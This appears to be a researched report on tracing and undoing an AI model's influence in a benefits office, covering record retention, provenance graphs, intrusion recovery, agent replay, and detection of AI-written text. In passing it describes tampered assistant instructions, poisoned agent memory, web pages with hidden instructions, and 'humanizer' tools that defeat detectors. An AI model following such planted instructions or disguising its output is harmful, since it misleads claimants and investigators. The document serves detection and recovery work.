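Such a comparison is possible only if the organisation has kept both documents, and the law is only starting to address this. On December 3, 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum telling federal prosecutors how to assess the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". Officials said in the announcement, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (US Department of Justice, 2026), that they wanted to make these assessments predictable.

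A DOJ memo tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did in connection with the AI, and of what the AI itself did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside firms. If the company chose zero data retention, meaning that the AI provider, with some exceptions, does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, prosecutors should examine whether that choice was reasonable. Companies often have privacy reasons for it, so prosecutors also have to consider whether the company kept other evidence.

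In the benefits office, zero data retention could protect a dishonest contractor. The summaries would survive in the claim files, but unless the office kept its own log, there might be no copy of the instructions the contractor had edited. The investigators could then show that the summaries were slanted, but not why.

*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and prescribes no recordkeeping procedure. Because the memo concerns companies, it would apply more readily to the contractor than to the office. Even with a complete account of what the AI did, investigators would not know what the caseworkers would have decided without it.

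Many logs are also deleted long before anyone suspects a slow influence. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Microsoft Entra, which manages identities and sign-ins, keeps its sign-in and audit logs for seven days on the free tier and 30 days on the paid ones, unless the customer sends them elsewhere. At the end of the ninth month, 30 days of logs would cover roughly that month alone. They would record sign-ins and administrative operations, but not the full content of an agent's work. New York's financial regulator warned in the same week that it may sometimes be impossible to verify whether a user or an AI agent took a particular action.

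US federal agencies have a general duty to document their decisions, but whether AI output counts as a record depends on how the agency uses it. Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, but the output may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision or circulates it. An AI summary of a doctor's letter that a caseworker used to deny a claim would probably qualify. But agencies may destroy "intermediary" records once the subsequent record exists. An agency that classed its summaries as intermediary could delete them as soon as it had written the decision notices, and investigators would lose the link between the doctor's letter and the denial. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts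 Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they create no records of their dealings with AI.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a firmer duty, but it does not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the providers and users of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for Annex III systems is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then,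 an office that kept its logs for only the minimum six months would, after nine months, have lost the logs from the first three.

### Archives from before generative AI

If investigators can't trust an organisation's own records, they can turn to archives from before late 2022. Some people compare these archives to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions and is valuable for radiation detectors because it contains no fallout. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that catalogues such sources of text, images and code, including GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of public software from February 2020 stored on film in a former mine in Svalbard. Another kind of baseline is wordfreq, a database of word frequencies. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024 because AI-generated text had polluted the web, but its data up to 2021 are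 still available.

The largest collection of dated web page copies is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The date of capture matters more than the date printed on the page. A copy captured in 2021 can't contain edits from 2025, but a page dated 2019 and first captured in 2025 might.

Website owners have begun to restrict this kind of copying because they fear AI companies will take their material from the archive. In August 2025, Reddit said it would block the Wayback Machine from most of its site. In January 2026, Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported that The Guardian and The New York Times had also limited the archive's access. These blocks don't remove existing copies, but future investigators will have fewer outside copies to check against. Governments can also remove their own material. After US agencies took down web pages and datasets in early 2025, Harvard's law library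 published a copy of more than 300,000 datasets from the government's data portal, digitally signed so users can check that nobody has altered them.

Routine records management puts the benefits office's own old files at risk. If the office destroys claims seven years after they close, the last ones closed before ChatGPT's release will be gone by the end of November 2029. Digitisation could contaminate the files sooner. If the office has an AI system transcribe its paper archive and then shreds the paper, even a doctor's letter from 1998 will no longer be a trusted record.

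## Where did the influence spread, and can the work be rerun without it?

Suppose investigators compare the warehouse worker's letter with the assistant's summary and see that the summary is softer. They then need to trace what else the summary affected. If they can, they may also be able to remove those effects by replay, which means rerunning the later work without the summary. Security researchers have built systems that trace and replay in this way on hacked computers. In September 2026, researchers did the same for AI agents and proved how much work it takes.

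### Tracing what came from what

A provenance graph is a diagram of where a set of items came from. Each item is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that someone or something made the second item from the first. Part of the graph for the warehouse worker's claim looks like this:

- doctor's letter → summary → denial → decision notice
- summary, along with thousands of others → briefing → policy memo → later denials
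- policy memo → other doctors' letters → new summaries

Software finds everything the softened summary may have affected by starting at the summary's node, following the arrows forward and marking each node it reaches. Security researchers call this mark "taint", and every item that has it counts as contaminated.

The software can also follow the arrows backwards to find where a suspicious item came from. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes a tool called BackTracker that does this. During normal use, it logs each time a program on a Linux computer starts another program, or reads or writes a file. If an administrator later finds a strange file, the tool starts a graph from that file, works through the log from the latest event to the earliest, and adds any event that could have affected something already in the graph. It uses time to rule events out, since a program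 that read a file at ten o'clock can't depend on what someone wrote there at eleven. Likewise, the memo can't have influenced a claim that a caseworker decided the week before the memo came out.

The logging slowed the computer by 9% in a demanding test and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day. A bigger obstacle is that the graph needs an arrow for each influence, and an office doesn't record them all. Programs open files through the operating system, where the tool can log the request. But there is no such record when a caseworker hears a colleague remark that most back complaints are weak. If the graph leaves out such conversations, the decisions they influenced will look unaffected.

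### Why almost everything ends up marked

Investigators could include the caseworkers as nodes and assume that whatever they read may affect everything they do afterwards. But if a caseworker reads one softened summary on the first morning and then decides forty claims a day for nine months, about 7,800 decisions are suspect. Any colleague who uses one of those decisions as a precedent becomes suspect too.

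Leaving people out of the graph only delays the problem. If each decision serves as a precedent for two later ones, one marked decision would lead to two, then four, then eight, and to more than 65,000 after sixteen rounds. In practice, many of the chains would overlap.

*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) measured this over-marking on a computer that ran a photo-album website. In one test, an attacker guessed a guest's password and uploaded two albums. Removing the attack's effects correctly took 39 repairs. The album software kept some general information in a file that it read on every visit, so once the attacker's visit had changed that file, Taser marked all later visitors' work as well. The researchers put this file and a similar one on a white list, so that Taser no longer passed the mark on through them. Taser then wrongly marked only 11 legitimate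 changes.

That result also depended on treating each visit as a fresh start. One server process handles many visitors in turn, and when the researchers let it stay marked after serving the attacker, the number of legitimate changes marked rose to 415 after a day and 701 after a week. A caseworker is more like the server that stays marked, since people remember the last file when they open the next one.

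White lists can also hide real damage. In another test, the researchers white-listed the password files because every login reads them. Two of Taser's settings then missed the attacker's second login and the pictures downloaded during it. The office faces the same choice with the memo. Everyone reads it, so letting the mark spread through it makes nearly all later decisions suspect, but white-listing it misses every denial it caused.

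Even so, a record of where something came from can be much more useful than its content. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for AI agents' memory operations, reports a test of seven ways to remove 30 planted false or harmful entries from an agent's memory. The score combined how much of the planted material the method removed, how much useful material it kept and whether the problem came back. Doing nothing and erasing everything both scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64, while software that inspected the content scored 0.036. The software was designed to recognise hidden commands and leaked secrets, not plausible falsehoods, so it would probably miss an entry like "reports some difficulty with prolonged standing".

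### From undoing to rerunning

Taser removed the attacker's changes and kept the legitimate ones, but it didn't reconstruct what legitimate programs would have done without the attack. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes a later system, Retro, that attempts this. Retro restores the affected files to an earlier version, deletes the attacker's action from the history and reruns the legitimate actions that depended on it.

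Retro reduces over-marking by checking whether an action's input changed. Suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file and a user, Alice, logs in afterwards. Her login reads the altered file, so Taser's strictest rules would mark it. But the login uses only her own entry, which the attack didn't change, so Retro doesn't rerun it. The benefits office could use the same check. If a corrected summary matches the old one on every point that matters to a decision, the office doesn't need to review that decision because of the summary.

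In tests of ten attacks, Retro repaired six without help. In two others, the user had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, the user had to redo some work by hand. Its logs for a website that handled conference papers took up 4 gigabytes a day, so an ordinary 2-terabyte disk could hold more than a year of them.

*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extended the approach to websites with a system called Warp. An administrator gives Warp the fix for a security hole, and Warp reruns the past as if the fix had always been in place. Nobody has to find the attack first. This would suit an office that knew the contractor had edited the assistant's instructions but not which claims were affected. Warp also records what users typed and clicked, and repeats it during the rerun. Repeating those actions makes sense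 if the users would have done the same thing anyway. But the caseworker might not have clicked "deny" after reading an accurate summary, so repeating the click would preserve the error.

These systems work best after short attacks. Kim and colleagues assumed that an administrator would promptly detect any intrusion with wide-ranging effects. If such an intrusion went unnoticed for long, Retro would have to rerun large parts of the system and ask the user to resolve many conflicts. They considered the assumption reasonable because attackers who want to stay hidden avoid making changes everywhere. It doesn't hold for an assistant that the office installed to process every file.

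### Making an AI agent forget

Agents that work for days or weeks have a similar problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what such agents do, identifies recovery as the remaining challenge and suggests that future systems replay an agent's work from safe checkpoints. Yao, Wei and colleagues developed a method for doing so in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026). It is meant to make an agent behave as if it had never seen an item, even after the agent has used that item in summaries and plans. The item might be a home address that the user wants forgotten, or a web page in which a security tool discovers hidden instructions hours after the agent read it.

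They describe a session as T steps. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a user's message or the result of a search, and moves from its previous state to a new one:

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The state R is everything reconstructible that the agent carries forward, including its working memory, unfinished plans and cache, which holds the language model's intermediate calculations for text it has already read. F is the model and the software around it. The unwanted item enters in the observation at step τ. The counterfactual is the same session with that item removed and every other observation unchanged. Forgetting is exact if the agent ends in the state it would have reached in the counterfactual session.

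The real and counterfactual sessions start in the same state and receive the same observations before step τ, so they are identical until then. The agent can therefore keep all its states up to step τ − 1, which the researchers call the clean prefix.

No output from step τ onward is certain to be free of the item's influence, because each step reads the whole of the previous state. Some of those outputs may not have used the item, but proving that would require tracing its influence through the model's calculations word by word, which the theory assumes nobody can do.

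The replay algorithm follows from these two facts:

1. Use the provenance graph to find where the item came from and the step τ at which it entered.
2. Mark everything that may depend on it.
3. Restore the last saved state from before step τ and cut the cache back to that point.
4. Go through the later observations in order, removing the item and keeping the rest. Rerun harmless tool calls or reuse their recorded results, but only simulate actions with outside consequences, such as sending an email, so that they don't happen twice.
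5. Calculate each new state from the cleaned observations until the end of the session.

Rerunning the session without the item takes T − τ + 1 steps if a saved state exists for step τ − 1. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer. In their model, a method can only look up something stored during the real session or run F to advance a state by one step. In the worst case, the item changed every state from step τ on, so the stored history contains no correct state later than τ − 1. The method then has to calculate all T − τ + 1 states from τ to T, and each run of F produces only one.

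In a session of 1,000 steps, if the item entered at step 900, the agent has to rerun 1,000 − 900 + 1 = 101 steps, about a tenth of a full restart. If it entered at step 100, the agent has to rerun 901 steps, which saves less than a tenth. Replay therefore loses most of its advantage when influence starts early and lasts for months. If the contractor edited the assistant's instructions before the first claim, τ is 1 and replay saves nothing. Gradual influence usually enters through many items, but the number of steps to rerun still depends on when the earliest one arrived.

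Investigators don't have to know exactly when the item entered (τ), because replaying from any earlier clean state gives the same result. If they know only that it entered between steps 600 and 900, they can start at 600 and rerun 401 steps. Starting too early only adds computing time, unlike setting a baseline's cut-off date too early.

### What the tests found

The researchers ran 280 test sessions, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In each one, the agent picked up a piece of information, used it in later work and then had to forget it. They compared replay with several simpler methods.

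After the researchers deleted the record from the agent's memory, the agent still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of sessions, depending on the set of tests, exactly as often as when they did nothing. When they asked an ordinary question, telling the agent to forget the information worked better than deleting the record. But in a smaller set of sessions, they asked in six different ways, including "what were you told to forget?", and the agent revealed the information in response to at least one of them every time.

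Another test looked for unstated influence on an agent's choices. A user ruled out one of two similar providers, then withdrew the preference. The baseline was an agent that had never seen the preference, which chose the other provider in 32% of episodes. When the researchers removed the original message but kept the agent's own notes, which paraphrased the preference, the agent still avoided the once-excluded provider in 80% of episodes. It never mentioned the preference, so a search for the forbidden words found nothing. Deleting a list of known phrases from the benefits office's files could likewise miss the assistant's claims, since caseworkers have put them into their own words.

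With replay, the figure fell to 32%, the same as after a full restart. When the researchers fixed the random choices, replay reproduced the restarted agent's output exactly in all 450 comparisons. On average, replay recalculated 133 tokens (word fragments), while a full restart recalculated 1,235.

Some of that saving has little to do with the method. A restart that reused the cached text from before the item entered needed 202 tokens, only about one and a half times as many as replay. Replay needed fewer because half of the later steps in the tests were unrelated to the item, and the software could identify them. That takes more information than the theory assumes or a real office would have. The sessions were also short, with only twelve turns after the item entered. The effect of timing still matched the proof. Replay used 14% as many tokens as a full restart when the item entered late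 and 91% as many when it entered early.

### Could the benefits office do this?

The proof assumes that the process gives the same result every time, that investigators can supply the inputs it would have received without the item, and that nothing after step τ had irreversible outside effects. The benefits office only partly meets these conditions.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so an exact rerun needs either settings that remove the randomness or a record of the random numbers. It also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. If only the random numbers are missing, the office can rerun each file several times. For example, if it summarises the warehouse worker's letter twenty times with the contractor's edits removed, and eighteen of the summaries mention the ten-minute limit, the original omission was probably not chance. Caseworkers'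 own work can't be rerun exactly, because no setting removes the variation in their judgment.

A rerun also can't correct a fault in the process itself, because it removes only an input. It can show what the contractor's edits did because the edited instructions were an input. But if the assistant learned to distrust rural clinics during its development, that distrust is part of F, and rerunning the same assistant will reproduce it. The office would need a different assistant to remove it.

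The condition on inputs holds reasonably well for letters that doctors wrote before the memo, but not for later letters, which they may have written to satisfy the memo. People who heard about the second report and never applied have no file to rerun. A more careful replay wouldn't help, because the theorem's counterfactual removes only the unwanted item and keeps every other later observation fixed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay doesn't cover what people would have said differently.

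The office also sent out 30,000 denials. Some claimants will have borrowed money, moved in with relatives or stopped seeing a doctor, and no rerun can change that. Even in software, resetting an agent's message history does not undo what the agent has already written to its environment, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out. Retro tries to compensate for such effects, for example by sending users a list of what has changed on their screens. When it can't, it stops and asks the administrator what to do. The office could likewise write to claimants and pay what it owes them, which would repair some of the harm but would not show investigators how those people would have lived if they had been paid on time.

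Other organisations may have acted on the denials too. A housing department might have refused someone help with rent because the benefits office had found them fit for work. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich) describes Aire, a system that passes repairs from one web service to another, even when some servers are temporarily unavailable. The housing department would still need its own records of which decisions it had based on the denial.

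The office can still rerun the assistant's part of the work. It could feed the original letters from before the memo to the same assistant, with the contractor's edits removed, and compare the new summaries with the old. If 9,000 of 33,000 summaries changed in ways that could affect a claim, investigators would know which decisions to examine first, but not how many of them a caseworker would have made differently.

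### Retracted trials

Work is easier to rerun when a fixed calculation produced the result and the inputs are published. A meta-analysis, for example, combines the results of several medical trials into one estimate of how well a treatment works. If a journal later retracts one of the trials, anyone who has the original figures can leave that trial out and recalculate the estimate.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, did this on a large scale in a project called VITALITY. They began with 1,330 retracted trials and followed citations forward. Of these, 312 had entered 4,095 meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews, which are structured surveys of the research on a question. Before removing any trials, they tried to reproduce each published result from its reported data, and succeeded for 3,902. The other 193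 did not match, often because the reviews had reported their data or methods incompletely. This check is worth copying, because if investigators can't reproduce the original result, they can't tell whether a change in the rerun comes from removing the trial or from a mistake in the method.

They then removed the retracted trials. After adjusting for the overlap between studies, they estimated how often the results changed:

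| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance gained or lost | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

One of these analyses compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea. Across all 19 trials, the risk of nausea was 36% higher with one drug than with the other, a statistically significant difference. The only three trials that had not been retracted showed no clear difference between the drugs.

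All the meta-analyses included retracted trials, but removing those trials changed neither the direction nor the significance of the result in about four-fifths of them. Tracing the retracted trials without rerunning the analyses would have made the problem look much larger than it was. Results were more likely to change in meta-analyses with few trials. In 205 cases, every trial had been retracted, so the analysis could not be rerun.

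The recalculation stopped where people began using the results. Xu and colleagues found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on reviews whose results had changed substantially. One of these reviews compared droperidol with a placebo for dizziness as a side effect, and all eight trials in that comparison had been retracted. A 2014 guideline that cited the review described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established. The guideline committee also had other evidence, and no formula can show what it would have written without those eight trials. The benefits office's memo is the same kind of document, because a manager read some evidence and made a judgement.

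Tracing an error doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. In the VITALITY study, 38% of the affected reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

Xu and colleagues could also begin with a public list of retractions. *Beyond retractions*, a BMJ Group commentary on their study, argues that retracted trials are a small part of a much larger problem with unreliable evidence. A graph can't show the effects of a flawed trial that nobody has identified as flawed. The benefits office can start from the summaries because it knows the assistant wrote them. But if a caseworker pasted a file into a private chatbot and copied the answer into the notes, the graph shows only a note by the caseworker.

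## How much did the AI write when nothing is labelled?

The benefits office has no record of how many of its caseworkers' notes came from private chatbots. Suppose each of the 100,000 claims has one note, signed by a caseworker. Investigators may want to know whether a chatbot wrote a particular note, for instance before they treat it as the caseworker's own view. Or they may want to know what share of all the notes chatbots wrote, and which months or teams had the highest share. The share is often easier to estimate, because investigators can measure a detection method's average error and correct for it without knowing which notes it got wrong.

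### Judging a single note

An AI-text detector judges from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Others measure how easily a language model could have predicted each word, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text.

The best detectors are now very accurate on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, caught 97% of fully AI-written texts when simply asked who wrote them. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts.

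AI writing is harder to detect in case notes because many are only a few lines long, and commercial detectors lose accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. A caseworker may also ask a chatbot to match the style of earlier notes. When the research group Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, three commercial detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages. Free tools can be much less accurate than commercial ones. BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-written.

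Notes that a person wrote and an AI then polished don't fit either category. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models improve only the grammar, flow and clarity of human-written reviews of scientific papers. Two commercial detectors labelled about 3% of the results as AI-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) let a model rewrite scientific abstracts more freely, and two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the rewrites. Neither flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Detectors can pick up that an AI changed the wording, but not how much of the thinking was the author's.

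### When few notes are contaminated

Even a small false-positive rate matters if people wrote most of the notes. Suppose chatbots wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 notes and a detector catches 97% of them.

| Share of human notes wrongly flagged | AI notes flagged | Human notes flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 970 | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 970 | 990 | 51% |
| 4.5% | 970 | 4,455 | 82% |

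False flags also accumulate for each writer. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two detectors on university application essays written before ChatGPT. With strict settings, the detectors wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the essays in any year. Counting the label "mixed" as a flag raised this to between 0.6% and 2.8%. Each applicant had submitted several essays, so in the worst year one detector flagged at least one essay from 12% of applicants. A caseworker writes thousands of notes, so a few flags are not evidence that the caseworker used AI.

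For the share, wrong flags are less of a problem if investigators know how common they are:

share written by AI = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the last row of the table, the detector flags 5.425% of the notes. The formula gives (5.425 − 4.5) ÷ (97 − 4.5), which is 1%, the correct answer. But if investigators believe the false-positive rate is 5%, they get about 0.5%, and if they believe it is 4%, they get about 1.5%. When contamination is rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, so investigators have to measure that rate very precisely.

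A detector's published false-positive rate may not hold for the text being checked. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, which contain hardly any AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language, possibly because of site templates. A newer commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, which suggests that the open version's flags were mistakes.

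Visokay and colleagues used a fuller version of the formula, in which error rates vary with language, page length and type of site. They estimated that 24% of all web pages, but only 6% of pages on .gov sites, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The benefits office can copy the most useful part of their method by running its detector on its own notes from before the earliest plausible exposure to AI. Any of these notes that the detector flags is a false positive, and they have the same forms, abbreviations and writers as the later notes.

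### Counting surplus words

Investigators can also skip the detector and count words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, took the idea from studies of the Covid pandemic that compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to 14.4 million abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2010 and mid-2024:

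1. For each word, they counted the share of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once.
2. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it.
3. They subtracted the projected share from the actual one.

The word "potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than projected, so AI had probably processed at least 4.5% of the abstracts. Counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group gave higher figures. The excess was 11.1 points for a group of 222 rarer words and 11.0 points for a separate group of ten common words.

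Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so the researchers checked what kinds of words had increased. During the pandemic, nearly all were words about the subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024, nearly all were style words, which a new disease would not explain. "Delves", for example, was 28 times as frequent as projected.

Suppose the word "underscores" appears in 1% of the benefits office's case notes from before AI and in 9% of its current ones. If caseworkers' own habits haven't changed, chatbots must have drafted at least about 8% of the current notes. The true share is probably higher, since some AI-drafted notes won't contain the word.

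### Estimating the mixture

To get from a floor to an estimate, investigators need to know how often AI-drafted notes use the word. Let α be the share of notes that AI drafted. If AI-drafted notes contain "underscores" 41% of the time, then

9% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 41%

and α = (9 − 1) ÷ (41 − 1) = 20%. To check this, 20% of 100,000 notes is 20,000, of which 8,200 contain the word. Of the other 80,000, 800 contain it. That makes 9,000 notes, or 9%.

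In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) did this with many adjectives at once to estimate how much of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences came from chatbots.

1. They collected about 40,000 reviews that people had written for one conference, ICLR, before ChatGPT.
2. They gave a model papers and the instructions for reviewers, and had it write reviews of its own.
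3. They counted how often each adjective appeared in a sentence of each kind. From these counts they calculated, for any sentence x, the probability P(x) that a human would produce that combination of adjectives and the probability Q(x) that the AI would.
4. They searched for the α that made the new reviews as a whole most probable.

The fourth step is called maximum likelihood. It means choosing α to maximise the sum, over all sentences, of

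log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

With only one word, this gives the same answer as the equation above. With many adjectives, no α fits every frequency exactly, so maximum likelihood gives the α that best fits them all together. The calculation doesn't require deciding who wrote any one sentence.

The method treats the adjectives as independent of each other, which they aren't, so the researchers tested it on their own mixtures of human and AI reviews, with a true α between 0% and 25%. The estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. For real reviews submitted after ChatGPT's release, the estimates ranged from 6.5% of sentences at one conference to 16.9% at another. Reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant rise. Having ChatGPT expand a reviewer's bullet points raised the estimate, but using it for light proofreading hardly did.

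The office has an advantage over these researchers because it can use thousands of its own assistant's summaries as AI text. However, summaries differ from case notes, and a private chatbot may write differently from the assistant. The choice of reference text can greatly affect the estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two research teams applied mixture methods to computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35% and 18%. The teams used different prompts and models to produce their AI text.

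The human reference text can also mislead. If one team of caseworkers has always written formally, a baseline pooled from the whole office will make that team's notes look AI-written. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this problem in scientific papers by running the mixture method on papers from 2021, when the true share of AI-written text should be close to zero. It uses a pooled baseline first, then a separate one for each country and field. The office could run the same test on each team's old notes.

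### The newest estimates

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid AI reference text by using a set of marker words so large that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. This raises the 41% in the equation to almost 100%, so the floor comes close to the true share. In simulations, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

They applied it to 1.2 million biomedical papers and estimated that 89% of those published in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. For abstracts alone, the figure was 68%. An earlier study by Kobak and colleagues found at least 10% for abstracts in 2024. The new method gives 31% for that year, so the gap between 10% and 68% comes partly from the change in method and partly from growing use.

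The 89% is the share of papers in which an AI edited any part of the text, whereas Liang and colleagues estimated a share of sentences. When the researchers compared passages of equal length, they found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections but only 32% from methods sections. In the benefits office, too, the share will be higher for whole files than for single notes, so investigators should decide which to measure before they compare months or teams.

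*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes informal analyses of how much AI wrote in federal court opinions, clinical trial registries and US companies' securities filings. The analyses found little sign of AI in the securities filings.

### When the words stop being a reliable sign

These word counts all assume that people would have kept writing as they did before, but people may pick up the AI's words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) couldn't establish that AI had caused the rise of such words in unscripted speech, because their use may already have been growing.

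Suppose the caseworkers have picked up "underscores" from the assistant and now use it in 3% of the notes they write themselves. The surplus falls to six points, so 8% was not a true floor, and α falls from 20% to about 16% (6 ÷ 38).

Methods that use large sets of marker words are especially sensitive to changes in human vocabulary. In one set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 83% of papers contained at least one marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, so they estimated that 68% of papers were AI-assisted. If 90% of unassisted papers contained a marker word by 2025, the same formula would give (95 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90), or 50%. The researchers think that human vocabulary changes less and more slowly than AI editing changes papers, and their results broadly agree with surveys in which scientists report their own use. Still, the assumption that human vocabulary has stayed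 at its 2022 baseline becomes weaker every year.

When a caseworker picks up a phrase like "reports some difficulty" from the assistant and later writes it without help, the note is contaminated even though no AI drafted it. For investigators, the surplus of such phrases may therefore be a better measure of the AI's influence than of how much it wrote.

Models change too. If an update in the fifth month makes the chatbot use "underscores" in only 11% of its notes, and it still drafts 20% of all notes, the word's overall frequency drops from 9% to 3%. Investigators who assume the chatbot still uses the word in 41% of its notes will conclude that it drafts only 5% of them all. They need reference text from each version of the chatbot and several groups of words to check against each other.

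Editing can also remove the signs of AI writing. After Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, the two detectors missed more than 96% of them. When Saha and colleagues paraphrased AI-written reviews with a different method, the detectors still labelled about 90% of them as AI or mixed. How well disguise works therefore depends on the tool. If someone had a reason to hide AI use, investigators can't assume that a low estimate means there was little of it.

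### Screening the numbers

Investigators can search text for adjectives that a chatbot overuses, but they need other methods for numbers such as severity scores or payment amounts. They can borrow screens from forensic accountants and competition authorities, who look for patterns that are rare in honestly produced figures.

One way to screen for invented figures is to check their first digits. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, such as a company's invoices, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. This is Benford's law, under which the share beginning with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. The test doesn't work for numbers with a narrow range. If the weekly benefit lies between $310 and $390, every payment begins with a 3, even when all the payments are genuine.

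Another screen looks for numbers that vary unusually little. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), by Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, examined prices before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. The average price fell by 16%, while the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, more than tripled. The conspirators had kept prices steady as well as high. An AI could have a similar effect without any conspiracy. If caseworkers used to score similar back complaints anywhere from 2 to 9, and now give nearly all of them a 4 or 5, the caseworkers may be copying the AI's suggestions.

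A third screen checks for breaks, meaning sudden changes in the level or variability of a series. Scores that bunch together from the week the assistant was introduced are a strong clue. But a new scoring guide could have the same effect, and a gradual change may leave no break.

The history of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, shows how well these screens work against a long and subtle distortion. LIBOR was an interest rate used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. For the dollar rate in 2008, 16 banks each reported the rate they expected to pay to borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the rest. Some banks reported false figures, either to benefit their traders' bets on the rate or, during the financial crisis, because a high borrowing cost would have made them look weak.

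In May 2008, *The Wall Street Journal* compared the banks' figures with the cost of insuring against their default and found that several banks were reporting suspiciously low rates. In *Tracking the Libor Rate* (2011), Abrantes-Metz and other colleagues used a digit screen and found that the second digits had departed from Benford's law for sustained periods in the later years of their data. *Libor Manipulation?* (2012), which she also co-wrote, found odd patterns in individual banks' figures but concluded that the evidence didn't fit a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate.

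In June 2012, Barclays admitted misconduct and agreed to pay about $450 million to US and British authorities. The British regulator had found at least 173 requests from traders for favourable dollar submissions between 2005 and 2009. It found these requests in emails and chat messages rather than by examining the submitted figures.

The traders' requests were hard to see in the published rate because each had little effect. If one of the middle eight banks lowered its figure by 0.01 percentage points and stayed among them, the average fell by only 0.00125 points. Traders also wanted the rate higher on some days and lower on others, so the changes didn't add up to a steady shift. The banks' figures barely moved in the year before the crisis, but this could have had an innocent cause, because the US Federal Reserve was also holding its own target rate at 5.25%.

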